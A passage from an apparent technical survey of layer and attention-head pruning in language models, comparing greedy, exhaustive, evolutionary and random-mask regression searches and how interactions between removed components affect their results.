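The search in *LAWFUL* is less likely to reveal redundancy between components, because its deletion orders can choose only among components that the first stage has added. The model processes each recording in short, overlapping windows, and one attention head in the smallest circuit attends mainly to the start of the window. Another head has a similar attention pattern but entered the circuit only at the 90% target. Chen, Parker and Arora take this as a sign of possible redundancy. At the lower targets, the second head had not been added,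 so no deletion order could have put it in place of the first.

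## Greedy sets compared with exhaustive search

Small examples prove that greedy removal can choose badly. To measure how often it does so in a real language model, we need to know the exact optimum, which is the set of a given size whose removal does the least damage. The only sure way to find it is to evaluate every set of that size. In *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove*, Su, Xiang and colleagues did this for four language models, removing whole layers instead of heads and evaluating about 53,000 pruned models.

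### Pairing layers to shrink the search

Even whole layers have too many combinations to test one by one. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, and there are about 226 million ways to remove 12 of them. Su and colleagues therefore treated each pair of adjacent layers as one unit, which leaves 16 units and only 8,008 ways to remove six of them. Their greedy search took about a second per pruned model. At that speed, testing all 8,008 sets takes about two and a half hours, while testing all 226 million would take more than seven years.

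| Model | Layers | Units | Most units removed | Sets to evaluate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 28 | 14 pairs | 6 | 6,475 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 34 | 17 pairs | 6 | 21,777 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 16 pairs | 6 | 14,892 |
| Qwen3-14B | 40 | 20 pairs | 4 | 6,195 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 28 | 28 single layers | 3 | 3,682 |

They removed a group by skipping its layers, which zero-ablates everything those layers would have added to the residual stream. The removal cost c(S) was the rise in average loss on 16 short passages of Wikipedia text. They stored the loss for every set, so they could run any search method by looking up results, without running the model again. All the methods use the same measurements, so any difference between them comes from the search.

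Pairing layers hides any interaction between the two layers of a pair. It also excludes sets that split a pair, so removing the best set of single layers may harm the model less than removing the best set of pairs. The single-layer run on Qwen3-1.7B showed the same pattern of interactions, but only for up to three layers. The optimum is also exact only for the passages used. On 16 other passages, the same set was the best in 13 of 17 settings, and Su and colleagues attribute the four disagreements to sampling noise.

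Grouping would help much less with attention heads. GPT-2 small has about 11 billion sets of six heads. Sixteen groups of nine heads would be few enough to test, but a name-mover and its backup might fall into the same group, where the test could not detect their redundancy. Exhaustive tests of heads have covered only small sets that researchers chose in advance, such as the ten IOI heads described earlier. A whole layer contains many heads and an MLP block, so greedy removal could work well on layers but badly on heads.

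### How close the searches came

SLEB, the greedy procedure of Song and colleagues, found the exact optimum at 13 of 20 budgets, where a budget is a particular number of units to remove from a particular model. A random guess would have a 1 in 8,008 chance of finding the best six of 16 groups. However, the 13 successes are not independent, because the 20 budgets come from only five greedy runs, each of which passes through every size in turn. At five of the budgets, the search had to choose only two units.

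In three of the seven misses, replacing one removed group with another would have given the optimum. In these cases, the optimum keeps a group between two removed stretches, but greedy removal had taken that group out early. For example, the optimal set to remove might be groups 5, 6 and 8, with group 7 kept. A greedy run that removed 7 first could end with 5, 7 and 8 because it cannot put 7 back.

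Su and colleagues tested a variant that allows such moves after the removals and needs no more evaluations than SLEB. It found the optimum in every randomised run at 16 budgets, and in some runs at two more. They designed it on Qwen3-1.7B, so its results on that model are weaker evidence than those on the others. It did not help on Qwen3-14B with three or four groups removed, because no exchange of one removed group for one kept group improves SLEB's set in those cases, and a search would have to exchange at least two groups at once to improve it.

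Fixed-ranking removal did much worse. With four groups removed, perplexity was 33% above the optimum on Qwen3-1.7B and 581% above it on Gemma. The groups that do the least damage when removed individually tend to be close together, so the fixed ranking removes an almost unbroken stretch of the network, much as it did when Song and colleagues pruned OPT-6.7B.

*No Free Swap* (Garcia, 2026) reports the same problem in GPT-2 Medium. Layers 2 and 3 did the least damage when removed separately, and removing layer 3 alone raised perplexity by 5.3%, but removing both raised it by 63.2%. When the search re-measured after removing layer 3, it selected layer 14 instead, and perplexity rose by only 11.7%. But re-measuring did worse than the fixed ranking in another of Garcia's tests, which removed two layers from Qwen3-8B. The fixed ranking selected layers 15 and 20 and raised perplexity by 3.7%, while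 the re-measured search selected 17 and 18 and raised it by 7.3%.

Several published methods are designed to remove a single unbroken block of layers. In the exhaustive search, a single block was sometimes optimal when fewer than four groups were removed. When four or more were removed, the optimal set in all four models always consisted of two or three separate stretches, and the best single block had 18% to 588% higher perplexity than the optimal set.

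### The interactions between layers

The Möbius decomposition introduced earlier splits each c(S) into individual effects and interactions, and the exhaustive data supply every term up to the largest set tested. A simple summary of the interactions is the average difference between c(S) and the sum of the individual effects, as a share of the average c(S). This share rose from 21% with two groups removed to 50% with six on Qwen3-1.7B, and from 7% to 25% on Llama, so single-layer scores become less useful as more groups are removed.

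Su and colleagues call a group critical if removing it alone more than doubles perplexity. Each model has three to five critical groups near the start of the network, and every exact optimum keeps all of them. The interaction between two critical groups is large and negative, which counts as complementarity in the terms used so far. This need not mean that the two groups cooperate. Removing one already ruins the model's predictions, so removing the other can do little further damage, whatever the two groups compute.

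Among the remaining groups, neighbours are redundant, and their positive interaction weakens with distance. An exponential curve fitted to the averages falls to about 37% of its starting value over 2.9 layers in Gemma and 6.4 layers in Llama, and the interaction is close to zero beyond about ten layers. An unbroken block contains as many close neighbours as possible, which explains why removing one does so much damage.

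These pairwise terms account for 52% to 76% of the departure from simple addition when three groups are removed. Interactions among three or more nearby groups account for the rest, and they grow as more groups are removed.

It might seem that a model with all the individual and pairwise terms would at least choose better sets than a fixed ranking. In fact it chooses disastrous ones. The sets it ranked as cheapest had perplexities 189 to 226,000 times worse than the optimum. Suppose that removing any one of four critical groups raises the loss by 5, and removing any two raises it by 6. Each pair then has an interaction of 6 − 10 = −4. For all four groups, the pairwise model adds four individual costs of 5 and six interactions of −4, which gives

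4 × 5 − 6 × 4 = −4

The pairwise model predicts that removing all four critical groups would make the model better than the intact one. The number of pairs grows faster than the number of groups, so the negative pairwise terms eventually outweigh the damage from removing each group alone. Interactions among three and four groups would correct the error, but the pairwise model leaves them out.

Pairwise models have had better results elsewhere. In *LLM Compression by Block Removal with Constrained Binary Optimization*, Jansen, Rausch and colleagues (2026) treat the choice of blocks as an Ising problem, a model from physics whose energy is a sum of individual and pairwise terms. They report that this energy predicts the pruned model's performance well. At 50% compression of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, their method scored almost 23 percentage points higher than other block-removal methods on MMLU,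 a broad test of knowledge. A pairwise model fails when its terms come from models that are already broken, so the two findings are compatible if this method's terms come from milder disturbances than complete removal, or if its search avoids critical layers.

### What causes neighbouring layers to interact

The positive interactions could have several causes, and Su and colleagues tested five.

| Possible cause | Test | Result |
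| --- | --- | --- |
| Skipping layers puts the residual stream in an unfamiliar state | Use each group's average update in place of zero | The interactions remained |
| Later layers restore what is missing | Measure how much of the removed update later layers put back | Correlation with the interactions only 0.17, against 0.72 for distance |
| The loss curves upwards as damage accumulates | Separate the effect of this curvature from each interaction | The curvature effect persists at long distances, where the interaction is zero |
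| Effects on the logits add up, and only the loss is non-additive | Compare the joint change in logits with the sum of the separate changes | They differ by 50% to 70% |
| Nearby layers compute similar things | Compare the layers' updates, allowing for distance | Some support in two models, little or none in the other two |

The test with average updates matters because zeros can cause spoofing. The interaction between neighbouring groups was clearly positive with both replacements (0.38 and 0.55), so it does not depend on using zeros. Su and colleagues conclude that it comes from losing the layers' computation.

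They also found little evidence of the self-repair seen in GPT-2 small. If later layers compensated for a removed layer until they were removed too, the interactions should be strongest where later layers restore most of the missing update, but the correlation was only 0.17. The test would miss other forms of compensation, such as a later head that promotes the right word without reproducing the missing update.

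The explanation based on similar layers is plausible but unproven. If two neighbouring layers have overlapping functions, either can partly compensate for the loss of the other. The similarity of their updates predicted the interactions in Qwen3-1.7B and Llama, with correlations of 0.37 and 0.36 after controlling for distance, but the correlation was only 0.11 in Qwen3-14B and −0.06 in Gemma.

### When a linear map fills the gap

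In all the results so far, nothing replaces the removed components. Engineers who prune layers often add a replacement. ReplaceMe, a method from 2025, fits a linear map that approximates what the removed layers did. Su and colleagues call this "repair", but it is different from self-repair, in which the surviving components compensate without an added replacement.

Take one unbroken stretch of removed layers. Let M be the output of the last MLP block before the gap, Y the rest of the residual stream at that point, and H the stream that the intact model has after the stretch, each with one row per token. The method chooses the matrix T that minimises

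‖MT − (H − Y)‖² + λ‖T‖²

where the second term keeps T from growing too large. The pruned model then passes on Y + MT instead of Y + M, which is as close to H as a linear map of M can bring it. In most architectures, T can be merged into the weights of that MLP block, so the pruned model is no slower than without it. Each separate stretch needs its own map.

Su and colleagues repeated the exhaustive search with these maps in place, keeping all the critical groups. The table gives perplexity at the largest number of removals tested.

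| Model | Groups removed | Intact model | Best set with an empty gap | The same set with fitted maps | Best set with fitted maps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 6 | 26.5 | 229.2 | 80.2 | 76.0 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 6 | 32.0 | 93.5 | 64.1 | 51.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6 | 13.7 | 84.2 | 44.1 | 35.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 4 | 15.0 | 23.1 | 25.6 | 19.1 |

Filling the gap with fitted maps also changes which set is best. Every optimum at these sizes is scattered over two or three stretches when the gap is empty, but with fitted maps it is a single block or a block and one other stretch. The best single block is now the optimum at nine of 18 budgets and within 5% of it at 13, whereas it could be nearly seven times worse than the optimum when the gap was empty.

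Maps help a scattered set of removed layers less than a contiguous one, and in Qwen3-14B they made the best scattered set worse. One map replaces a whole contiguous stretch and is fitted to the stream after its last layer, so it can make up for losses that arise only when neighbouring layers are removed together. Maps for separate stretches can't make up for the losses caused by removing those stretches together, because each map is fitted with the rest of the network intact.

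Greedy removal also comes closer to the optimum when the search includes the fitted maps. Su and colleagues' version, which fits the maps for every candidate before measuring it, found the exact optimum at every budget on both Qwen3 models and came within 0.2% of it on Llama and 3.4% on Gemma. This fits the view that strong interactions between neighbours cause many of the greedy errors, since the maps weaken those interactions. The maps have to be used during the search. In tests with a quarter or more of the layers removed, sets that SLEB chose without maps had 19% higher perplexity on average once the maps were added. Sets chosen with the maps had about four times the perplexity when the maps were removed.

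A claim that layers are redundant is incomplete without a description of what, if anything, replaces them. The layers in the best block look dispensable when a linear map replaces them, but important when nothing does. Removing the layers without a replacement tests whether the model needs their output at all, while replacing them with a fitted map tests whether it needs anything from them that a linear function of an earlier output cannot supply. A linear map might replace a block successfully because the block's computation is nearly linear on ordinary text, even though the model depends heavily on that computation.

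### The text used for scoring

The choice of text and task can change the result just as much. Llama-3.1-8B gets 68.4% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%. When Su and colleagues removed eight layers by greedy search with fitted maps, scoring each candidate on Wikipedia text, the model's score fell to 27.0%. When they instead scored the candidates on a few hundred MMLU questions, the search removed deeper layers and the model got 67.6%. The middle layers that the first search removed matter little for predicting Wikipedia text, but the model needs them to answer MMLU questions.

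The exact optima have the same limitation, because they minimise loss on Wikipedia text. In 10 of 14 settings, the set with the lowest perplexity was also the most accurate on five multiple-choice tests, or within one standard error of the most accurate. In the other four, a different set was 2 to 7 points more accurate.

Kim, Yun and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Layer Redundancy* that this choice, which they call the calibration configuration, matters more than the search method. They compared seven search methods on three 8-billion-parameter models, removing seven or nine layers without fitting a replacement. Each search minimised either perplexity on C4 or a score based on how clearly the model preferred the right answers to commonsense questions. The table shows C4 perplexity for the searches that minimised it. Beam search kept the five best sets at each step, and the pairwise method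 adapts the one from Jansen and colleagues.

| Model | Layers removed | Fixed ranking | Greedy | Beam search | Pairwise | Best of seven methods |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA3 8B | 7 | 16.71 | 16.70 | 16.70 | 17.21 | 16.70 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 9 | 23.25 | 22.18 | 21.98 | 26.62 | 21.98 |
| LLaMA3.1 8B | 7 | 16.72 | 16.58 | 16.58 | 16.85 | 16.58 |
| LLaMA3.1 8B | 9 | 22.71 | 21.71 | 21.28 | 28.26 | 21.28 |
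| Qwen3 8B | 7 | 22.20 | 19.92 | 19.92 | 34.74 | 19.83 |
| Qwen3 8B | 9 | 29.51 | 23.97 | 23.97 | 63.13 | 23.62 |

Greedy removal is within about 2% of the best result in every row, and beam search improves on it in only two rows. This agrees well with SLEB's frequent success in the exhaustive tests, although nobody knows the exact optimum here. The fixed ranking is nearly as good on the LLaMA models but 23% worse than greedy removal on Qwen3 with nine layers removed. So the claim that search adds little does not hold for every model, and the fixed ranking's 581% excess on Gemma is a much stronger counterexample.

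The pairwise method did acceptably on both LLaMA models with seven layers removed but badly on Qwen3. Kim and colleagues replaced its original scoring function with their own measure, so this is not a direct test of the method Jansen and colleagues proposed.

The evidence that calibration matters more than the search method comes mostly from perplexity. Changing the calibration altered average perplexity by a factor of ten to a thousand, while changing the search method usually altered it by a factor of less than ten. But part of this difference is expected, since a search that minimises perplexity should reach lower perplexity than one that minimises something else. The two choices affected accuracy about equally. Changing the calibration moved average accuracy by at most 5.76 points, and changing the search method moved it by up to 7.51. Kim and colleagues also changed the text and the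 scoring rule together, so their separate effects are unknown, and they used only one random seed.

Their Qwen3 results also make it harder to read a pruned set as a list of unimportant layers. With nine layers removed, greedy removal and two broader searches reached C4 perplexities of 23.97, 24.24 and 23.62, yet the sets chosen by the seven methods overlapped little. Together, the methods removed 22 different layers, and no layer was in all seven sets. Some of the seven sets were poor, but if several quite different sets give almost the same perplexity, a layer's presence in one of them is little evidence of how important that layer is. Even finding the exact optimum would not solve this, because its perplexity might be only slightly lower than that of a very different set.

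### Broader searches

Garcia also compared beam search with simpler methods, including a greedy rule that ranks layers without measuring any removals. The rule swaps two layers, measures how much the model's predictions change, and ranks each layer by the smallest change that any of its swaps causes. It then removes layers in that order, skipping any layer next to one already chosen. Removing three layers from GPT-2 Medium with this rule raised perplexity by 21.6%, compared with 13.1% for a beam search that kept three sets at each step. The beam search evaluated the pruned models themselves, and many more of them, so its advantage may come from better measurements and not from keeping several sets.

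A comparison of beam search with SLEB on Qwen3-8B is closer to a test of the search itself. Removing five layers raised perplexity by 20.8% with beam search and 46.2% with SLEB. But beam search chose its layers using the same test text Garcia used for evaluation, while SLEB used other text. When both methods chose layers using the same training text, separate from the test text, the increases were 30.0% and 32.3%, with widely overlapping confidence intervals.

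Garcia also ran the greedy search directly on the test text. With five layers removed, it reached the same perplexity as beam search, 14.63, after 170 evaluations instead of about 400. The two methods also tied on Llama-3.1-8B with six layers removed. Beam search appears far ahead in Garcia's comparison at a limit of 400 evaluations only because greedy search had removed 13 layers by then and beam search five.

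Evolutionary search can correct a greedy mistake because it can restore a removed layer. In *EvoPress*, Sieberling, Kuznedelev and colleagues (2024) start from the best of several random sets of removed components. They make copies of the set, swap a few removed components for kept ones in each copy, and continue from the best copy if it improves on the current set. To check the method, they evaluated all 8,008 ways of removing six of 16 pairs of adjacent layers from Llama-3-8B. The search found the optimum after 56 evaluations. Greedy removal would need 81 evaluations and might not find it. This was a single illustration, so it doesn't show how often the search succeeds across many budgets.

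Sieberling and colleagues also found a case in which removing more components improved the model. Removing one set of components from Llama-3-8B raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 5.54 to 188.01, but removing the same components and several others raised it only to 24.39. Adding up individual scores cannot predict such a reversal if every score is positive, because each further removal then adds to the expected damage. In the same model, the average damage from removing layers separately predicted the joint damage well for random sets of two or four layers, but it became less reliable as the sets grew.

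Their results on Llama-2-7B extend to pruning half the network, which is further than the exhaustive tests went. The table gives perplexity on web text. The fixed ranking scores each layer by the model's perplexity when only that layer is removed.

| Share removed | Fixed ranking | Greedy (SLEB) | Evolutionary search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12.5% | 8.57 | 7.71 | 7.61 |
| 25% | 11.81 | 10.21 | 10.06 |
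| 37.5% | 20.37 | 17.29 | 16.09 |
| 50% | 68.79 | 51.30 | 34.20 |

Greedy removal with SLEB is almost as good as evolutionary search when up to a quarter of the network is removed, and at a quarter it did slightly better on Wikipedia text. When half the network is removed, its perplexity is 50% higher than that of evolutionary search. Evolutionary search had the advantage of removing attention and MLP blocks separately, while SLEB removed whole layers. But BlockPruner, the greedy method of Zhong and colleagues, can also remove these blocks separately, and its perplexity was 52.28 with slightly less than half of the network removed, so finer units alone do not explain the difference.

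The exhaustive tests removed at most 43% of the layers in Qwen3-1.7B, 35% to 38% in Gemma and Llama, and 20% in Qwen3-14B. Greedy removal did well in these tests, and in this range it also stays close to evolutionary search. A run that continues until only a few components remain goes far beyond this range, and readers are most likely to call those remaining components essential.

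## Important sets estimated from random joint removals

Greedy, beam and evolutionary searches use the results so far to choose which sets to test next. Another approach is to ablate many random sets, record the model's score for each, and fit a statistical model that predicts the score from the list of missing components. The fitted model can then estimate how much removing an untested set would lower the score. The random sets are chosen independently, so a misleading early result can't affect which sets are tested later. Ding and colleagues' surrogate for layers worked similarly. Researchers disagree about whether a fitted model for attention heads needs to include interactions between them.

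### Predicting the score from the missing heads

Call each random set a mask, and let z_i be 1 if the mask removes head i and 0 if it keeps it. A first-order regression assumes that the effects of removals add up:

score ≈ β₀ + Σ β_i z_i

Here β₀ estimates the intact model's score and −β_i estimates the loss from removing head i. There are often more heads than masks, so many different sets of coefficients would fit the data equally well. Researchers therefore often use the LASSO, which minimises

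(1/2M) Σ (score_m − predicted score_m)² + λ Σ |β_i|

where the first sum is over the M masks. The second term penalises large coefficients and sets many of them to exactly zero, which suits a task that depends on only a few heads.

Even this additive model can detect a head that has no effect when removed alone. Suppose each mask removes every head independently with probability p. With enough masks and no penalty, the estimate for head i is

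−β_i = Σ I(T) p^(|T| − 1), summed over all sets T that contain i

This is the average marginal effect of head i when a share p of the other heads is missing. In Game 1, heads A and B were interchangeable and jointly worth 6 points, while C was worth 4 on its own. Removing A or B alone has no effect, but each gets an estimate of 3 from masks that remove half the heads and 0.12 from masks that remove 2%.

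However, the additive model doesn't show that A and B can replace each other. With half the heads missing, its estimates equal the Shapley values, 3, 3 and 4, and lead to the same wrong choice of A and B as the cheapest pair to remove. Adding a term for each pair solves this:

score ≈ β₀ + Σ β_i z_i + Σ β_ij z_i z_j

The fit now gives A and B individual effects of zero and a joint effect of −6 on the score, and it correctly selects C with either A or B.

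Estimating the joint effect of a pair of heads requires masks that remove both. If 5,000 masks each remove half the heads, about 1,250 of them will remove any given pair. If 100 masks each remove 2% of the heads, the expected number is 0.04, so most pairs are never removed together. A group of 96 heads also has 4,560 pairs and 142,880 triples to fit, and Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, point out that listing every interaction soon becomes infeasible. Their method instead assumes that only a few interactions matter and uses error-correcting codes to construct masks for finding them.

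### How ProxySPEX finds interactions

SPEX still needs about 20,000 model runs to find interactions of up to five inputs among 100. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, reduced the number of runs about tenfold by assuming that interactions are hierarchical, meaning that when a large set of inputs interacts strongly, its smaller subsets usually have strong effects too. They tested this assumption on words in film reviews and on images with captions, and found that for the strongest interactions, more than 80% of the subsets with one input left out also had some of the strongest effects. They did not run this test on attention heads.

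ProxySPEX first runs the model on masks drawn uniformly from all possible sets, so the average mask removes half the components. It then fits gradient-boosted trees to the resulting scores. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether a particular head is present, and each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. A path that tests two heads can represent their interaction. The method converts the trees into a sum of terms for individual heads and sets of heads, and keeps only the largest terms. Finally, an integer program, which optimises over yes-or-no choices, finds the set of a given size with the best predicted score.

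Trees are also built greedily, by choosing at each point the question that most improves the prediction. Such trees find redundancy fairly easily under these masks, because A and B each have a clear average effect when half the heads are missing. They are worse at finding an interaction whose smaller subsets show no effect, such as the earlier function that depends on whether an odd number of inputs are 1. In simulations, Butler and colleagues confirmed that their method performs poorly on sparse interactions of this kind.

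### Pruning three layers at a time

Butler and colleagues tested the method on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with 231 multiple-choice questions on American history from MMLU. They pruned heads in three groups of layers separately, each with 96 heads, and left the rest of the model intact. For each group, they scored 5,000 random masks on 120 of the questions, which took about two and a half hours on one GPU. They fitted both ProxySPEX and a first-order LASSO to these scores, used each fit to choose which heads to keep, and tested the pruned models on the other 111 questions. For each target size, they also tried 5,000 random sets and kept the one that scored best on the same 120 questions.

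ProxySPEX had the highest test accuracy in all nine comparisons. Butler and colleagues' conference poster gives the size of the gains but not the baseline they are measured against. It also reports how the fitted model's "spectral energy", the sum of its squared coefficients, is divided between individual heads and interactions.

| Layers | Individual heads | Interactions within a layer | Interactions across layers | Gain with 50%, 66% and 83% of heads kept |
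| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1–3 | 80% | 8% | 12% | 11%, 2%, 4% |
| 14–16 | 67% | 23% | 10% | 6%, 1%, 5% |
| 30–32 | 51% | 39% | 10% | 1%, 3%, 3% |

Each question is worth 0.9 percentage points, and the standard error of an accuracy near 75% on 111 questions is about 4 points, so most of these gains are small compared with the noise. With half the heads kept, the gain is largest in the early layers, where interactions have the smallest share, and smallest in the last layers, where interactions have the largest share. One would expect the opposite pattern if modelling interactions caused the gains.

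The comparison also leaves out greedy removal. Removing 48 of 96 heads greedily takes 3,480 evaluations, fewer than the 5,000 that ProxySPEX used, so it would have been a practical baseline. ProxySPEX did better than an additive fit and random search in this test, but the test doesn't show whether random masks yield better sets than greedy removal.

The share of within-layer interactions rises from 8% to 39% with depth. Only a third of the possible pairs are within a layer, so interactions in the last layers are strongly concentrated among heads in the same layer. In their 2026 article *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs*, Butler, Kang and colleagues say that most of the contribution in later layers comes from these within-layer interactions. They make up about four fifths of the interaction energy in layers 30–32, but individual heads account for half the total, so the claim is too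 strong.

Heads in the same layer cannot change each other's outputs, so these interactions must arise later, for example in an MLP block or when the model's logits are turned into a right or wrong answer. The ablation procedure may also create some of them. After zeroing heads, Butler and colleagues scaled up the layer's remaining output to compensate, so removing half the heads doubled the output of the rest. The effect of each head therefore depends on how many others in its layer are missing, even if their computations are unrelated.

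A large share for individual heads doesn't mean that the heads act independently, either. If A and B are interchangeable and nothing else matters, then with masks that remove half the heads, two thirds of the energy goes to A and B individually and one third to their interaction. By this measure, a network of only redundant pairs would look about as linear as layers 14–16.

### Searching 1,024 heads without interactions

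Bair, Xu and colleagues use a purely additive model in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* to find a few heads whose removal damages one ability and leaves others intact. Their method borrows from compressed sensing, the theory of recovering a signal from few measurements when most of its entries are zero. If k of N heads matter and their effects add up, the number of masks needed grows roughly in proportion to k log(N/k). For five of 1,024 heads, that is about 27 times some constant.

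Bair and colleagues zeroed 1% to 5% of the heads in each mask. They used stratified masks, which remove every head about equally often, because purely random masks would by chance remove some heads much more often than others. They then fitted a LASSO to the scores and selected the five heads with the most negative coefficients. Any interactions between heads count as noise in this fit.

Removing the five heads lowered scores on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, by 22.8 to 60.5 points across six Llama and Qwen models. The average score on four general tests fell by at most 1.3 points. Keeping the selected heads and removing most of the others gave poor results, so Bair and colleagues call the heads necessary but not sufficient.

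They also compared the method with greedy damage search and a fixed ranking by single ablations. The table shows the percentage fall in performance after removing five heads from Llama-3.1-8B.

| Ability | Greedy damage search, 5,120 evaluations | Fixed ranking, 1,024 evaluations | Stratified masks, 100 or 200 evaluations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| School mathematics | 55.4 | 47.9 | 48.4 |
| Writing code | 20.0 | 17.0 | 16.0 |
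| Swearing when asked | 87.5 | 59.9 | 85.4 |
| Rhyming | 59.3 | 43.4 | 34.5 |

Stratified masks did about as much damage as the fixed ranking on mathematics and code, much more on swearing and less on rhyming. They used a fraction of the evaluations, not counting those needed to choose the settings. Bair and colleagues recommend trying 100, 200 and 300 masks, each with 1%, 2% and 5% of heads removed, and keeping the combination that does the most damage. Running all nine combinations takes 1,800 evaluations, more than the fixed ranking needs.

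Bair and colleagues excluded "universal" heads, whose removal harms many abilities, so the selected heads are also not the most damaging overall. Removing head 1.29 alone lowers the GSM8K score by 77.3 points, more than removing all five selected mathematics heads does.

That head may also help explain ProxySPEX's result for the early layers. Removing it lowers the model's MMLU score from 68.0% to 23.2%, which is about what random guessing would score. It is in the second layer, so about half of the masks for layers 1–3 would have removed it. A single head with such a large effect could account for much of the 80% share, even if the other early heads interact strongly.

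### Are the interaction terms needed?

Bair and colleagues say that modelling interactions is unnecessary for their purpose. To support this, they ran ProxySPEX on the mathematics task with 500 masks, searching only layers 14 to 16.

| Method | Masks | Heads searched | Fall in GSM8K score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ProxySPEX | 500 | 96 | 41.9 |
| Additive fit | 300 | 1,024 | 41.1 |
| Additive fit | 100 | 1,024 | 34.1 |

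This test of ProxySPEX is weak because it used 500 masks, whereas Butler and colleagues used 5,000 for each group of layers. That leaves nine times as many pairs of heads as measurements. But ProxySPEX had far fewer heads to choose from, and these included 15.13 and 16.21, which alone account for a 35-point fall. The results also vary between runs. In another experiment, the additive fit with 300 masks lowered the score by 52.4 points on average, so the 0.8-point difference between the methods is weak evidence that either is better.

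Bair and colleagues' claim is reasonable if the aim is to find one or two dominant heads. Heads 15.13 and 16.21 appeared in the mathematics list of every method they tried, including an additive fit to unstratified masks. On code, swearing and rhyming, only one head appeared in every list. Beyond these leading heads, the lists mostly differed.

But their results don't support the idea that effects add up. Greedy damage search did more damage than the fixed ranking in all four rows of the first table, by 3 to 28 points. If effects were additive, both methods would select the same heads from the same measurements. The clearest case is swearing, which fell by 81.8% when head 11.2 was removed alone but by only 59.9% when it was removed with four other heads from the fixed ranking. The test has just 12 prompts, so some of this may be noise, but if each of the five removals reduces swearing and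 the effects are additive, removing all five heads can't reduce it less than removing one of them.

Interactions matter more in the pruning that Butler and colleagues studied. Five heads form ten pairs, while the 48 heads removed when half a group is pruned form 1,128. Interactions that are small on average can therefore add up to a large effect. In principle, a model with interactions should be more reliable for large removals, but the nine noisy comparisons in the ProxySPEX study are not strong evidence of this.

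### Three tests of the same heads

Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, applied three kinds of removal to Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. He tested each model on six kinds of question, such as arithmetic, dates and whether a number is odd or prime, and scored it by the log-probability of the right answer.

He first removed each head on its own and ranked the heads by selectivity, which is the damage to one kind of question minus the largest damage to any other kind. He then used this fixed ranking to remove the top head, the top three together and the top five together. Removing the top five did selective damage in 13 of the 18 combinations of model and question type.

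Next, he tested all 31 non-empty subsets of each top five, which is enough to calculate every interaction among those heads. His appendix lists the single and joint effects. In the six cases below, the joint effect is 5% to 24% smaller than the sum of the single effects.

| Model and questions | Sum of five single effects | Joint effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen, arithmetic | 0.385 | 0.364 |
| Qwen, properties of numbers | 0.286 | 0.242 |
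| Llama, arithmetic | 0.184 | 0.166 |
| Llama, properties of numbers | 0.631 | 0.545 |
| Mistral, arithmetic | 1.062 | 0.951 |
| Mistral, properties of numbers | 0.718 | 0.543 |

None of these sets is redundant overall. But the ranking selects heads whose removal alone does damage, so a backup head is unlikely to be among the top five. Testing every subset of the top five cannot reveal redundancy with heads outside it.

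Random masks cover all the heads. Quirke used 256 masks that each removed 32 heads, and fitted the scores with a greedy regression that adds one head at a time, up to 20. He then used 1,024 masks that each removed only eight heads, to reduce the general damage from large removals. The masks recovered the leading head for Qwen on arithmetic (head 23.12) and for Llama on questions about properties of numbers (head 28.19), but not all of the top-five sets.

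This disagreement doesn't show which method is wrong, because the two rankings could differ even without noise. Single ablations measure a head's effect in the intact model, while the masks measure it with 7 or 31 other heads missing. Quirke also found that in several Llama and Mistral cases, many heads each had a mild effect. A regression that assumes only a few heads matter is poorly suited to such cases.

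### How many masks, and how large

Quirke's two sets of masks contain 8,192 removals each. Llama-3-8B has 1,024 heads, so each set removes each head about eight times. The smaller masks give a clearer estimate of each head's own effect, because fewer other removals add noise to each score. But they are worse for finding redundancy, because they remove the average pair of heads together only 0.05 times, compared with 0.24 times for the larger masks.

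Large masks often break the model. Bair and colleagues identified three universal heads in Llama-3.1-8B. A random mask includes at least one of them about 6% of the time when it removes 2% of all heads, about 14% when it removes 5%, and about 88% when it removes half. Once the model fails at everything, removing another head has no visible effect. Butler and colleagues could remove half the heads in a group partly because they left the other 29 layers intact.

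More masks give more reliable results. When Bair and colleagues increased the number of masks from 100 to 300, the average drop in GSM8K score from removing the five selected heads grew from 40.6 to 52.4 points. The selected heads also included more of the fixed ranking's top five, 53% instead of 33%. This overlap measures agreement between the methods rather than accuracy, because the fixed ranking is not a correct list of jointly important heads.

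An additive fit can still be a useful first step. *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026), a study of language models that pass internal states to each other, fits a LASSO to 200 masks over 1,152 heads. It treats the result as a rough ranking and explicitly does not assume that heads act independently. Testing the leading heads in combination would then take far fewer evaluations than searching the whole model for interactions.

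### Random sets as a control

Random sets also provide a baseline for judging the damage from removing a selected set. In Llama-3.1-8B, Bair and colleagues found that removing five random heads lowered the GSM8K score by 6.0 points on average, with a standard deviation of 5.8. Removing the selected heads lowered it about seven times as much.

The comparison can also show that a ranking has failed. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026) tested heads in Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity. Removing up to 50 heads that ranked highest for information about gene regulation did no significant harm, while removing random heads did. Without the random sets, one might have concluded that the task hardly depends on attention heads.

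A random set of the same size controls only for the number of removals. If the chosen heads are all in early layers, the random heads should come from those layers too, since damage there affects more of the network. A test of whether a particular combination matters also needs control sets that do similar damage, as in Gong and colleagues' comparison with the name-movers. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) excludes the 20 highest-ranked components from its random sets, which prevents overlap with the components under test. If the ranking is at all accurate, this exclusion also makes the random sets less harmful than sets drawn from all components.

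Retraining can remove most of the difference between chosen and random sets. Budhraja, Pande and colleagues (2020), in *On the weak link between importance and prunability of attention heads*, removed random heads from translation models and BERT, then trained the remaining weights further. Removing 60% of the heads from the translation models lowered BLEU by at most 0.15, and removing half of BERT's heads lowered accuracy by less than one point on average.

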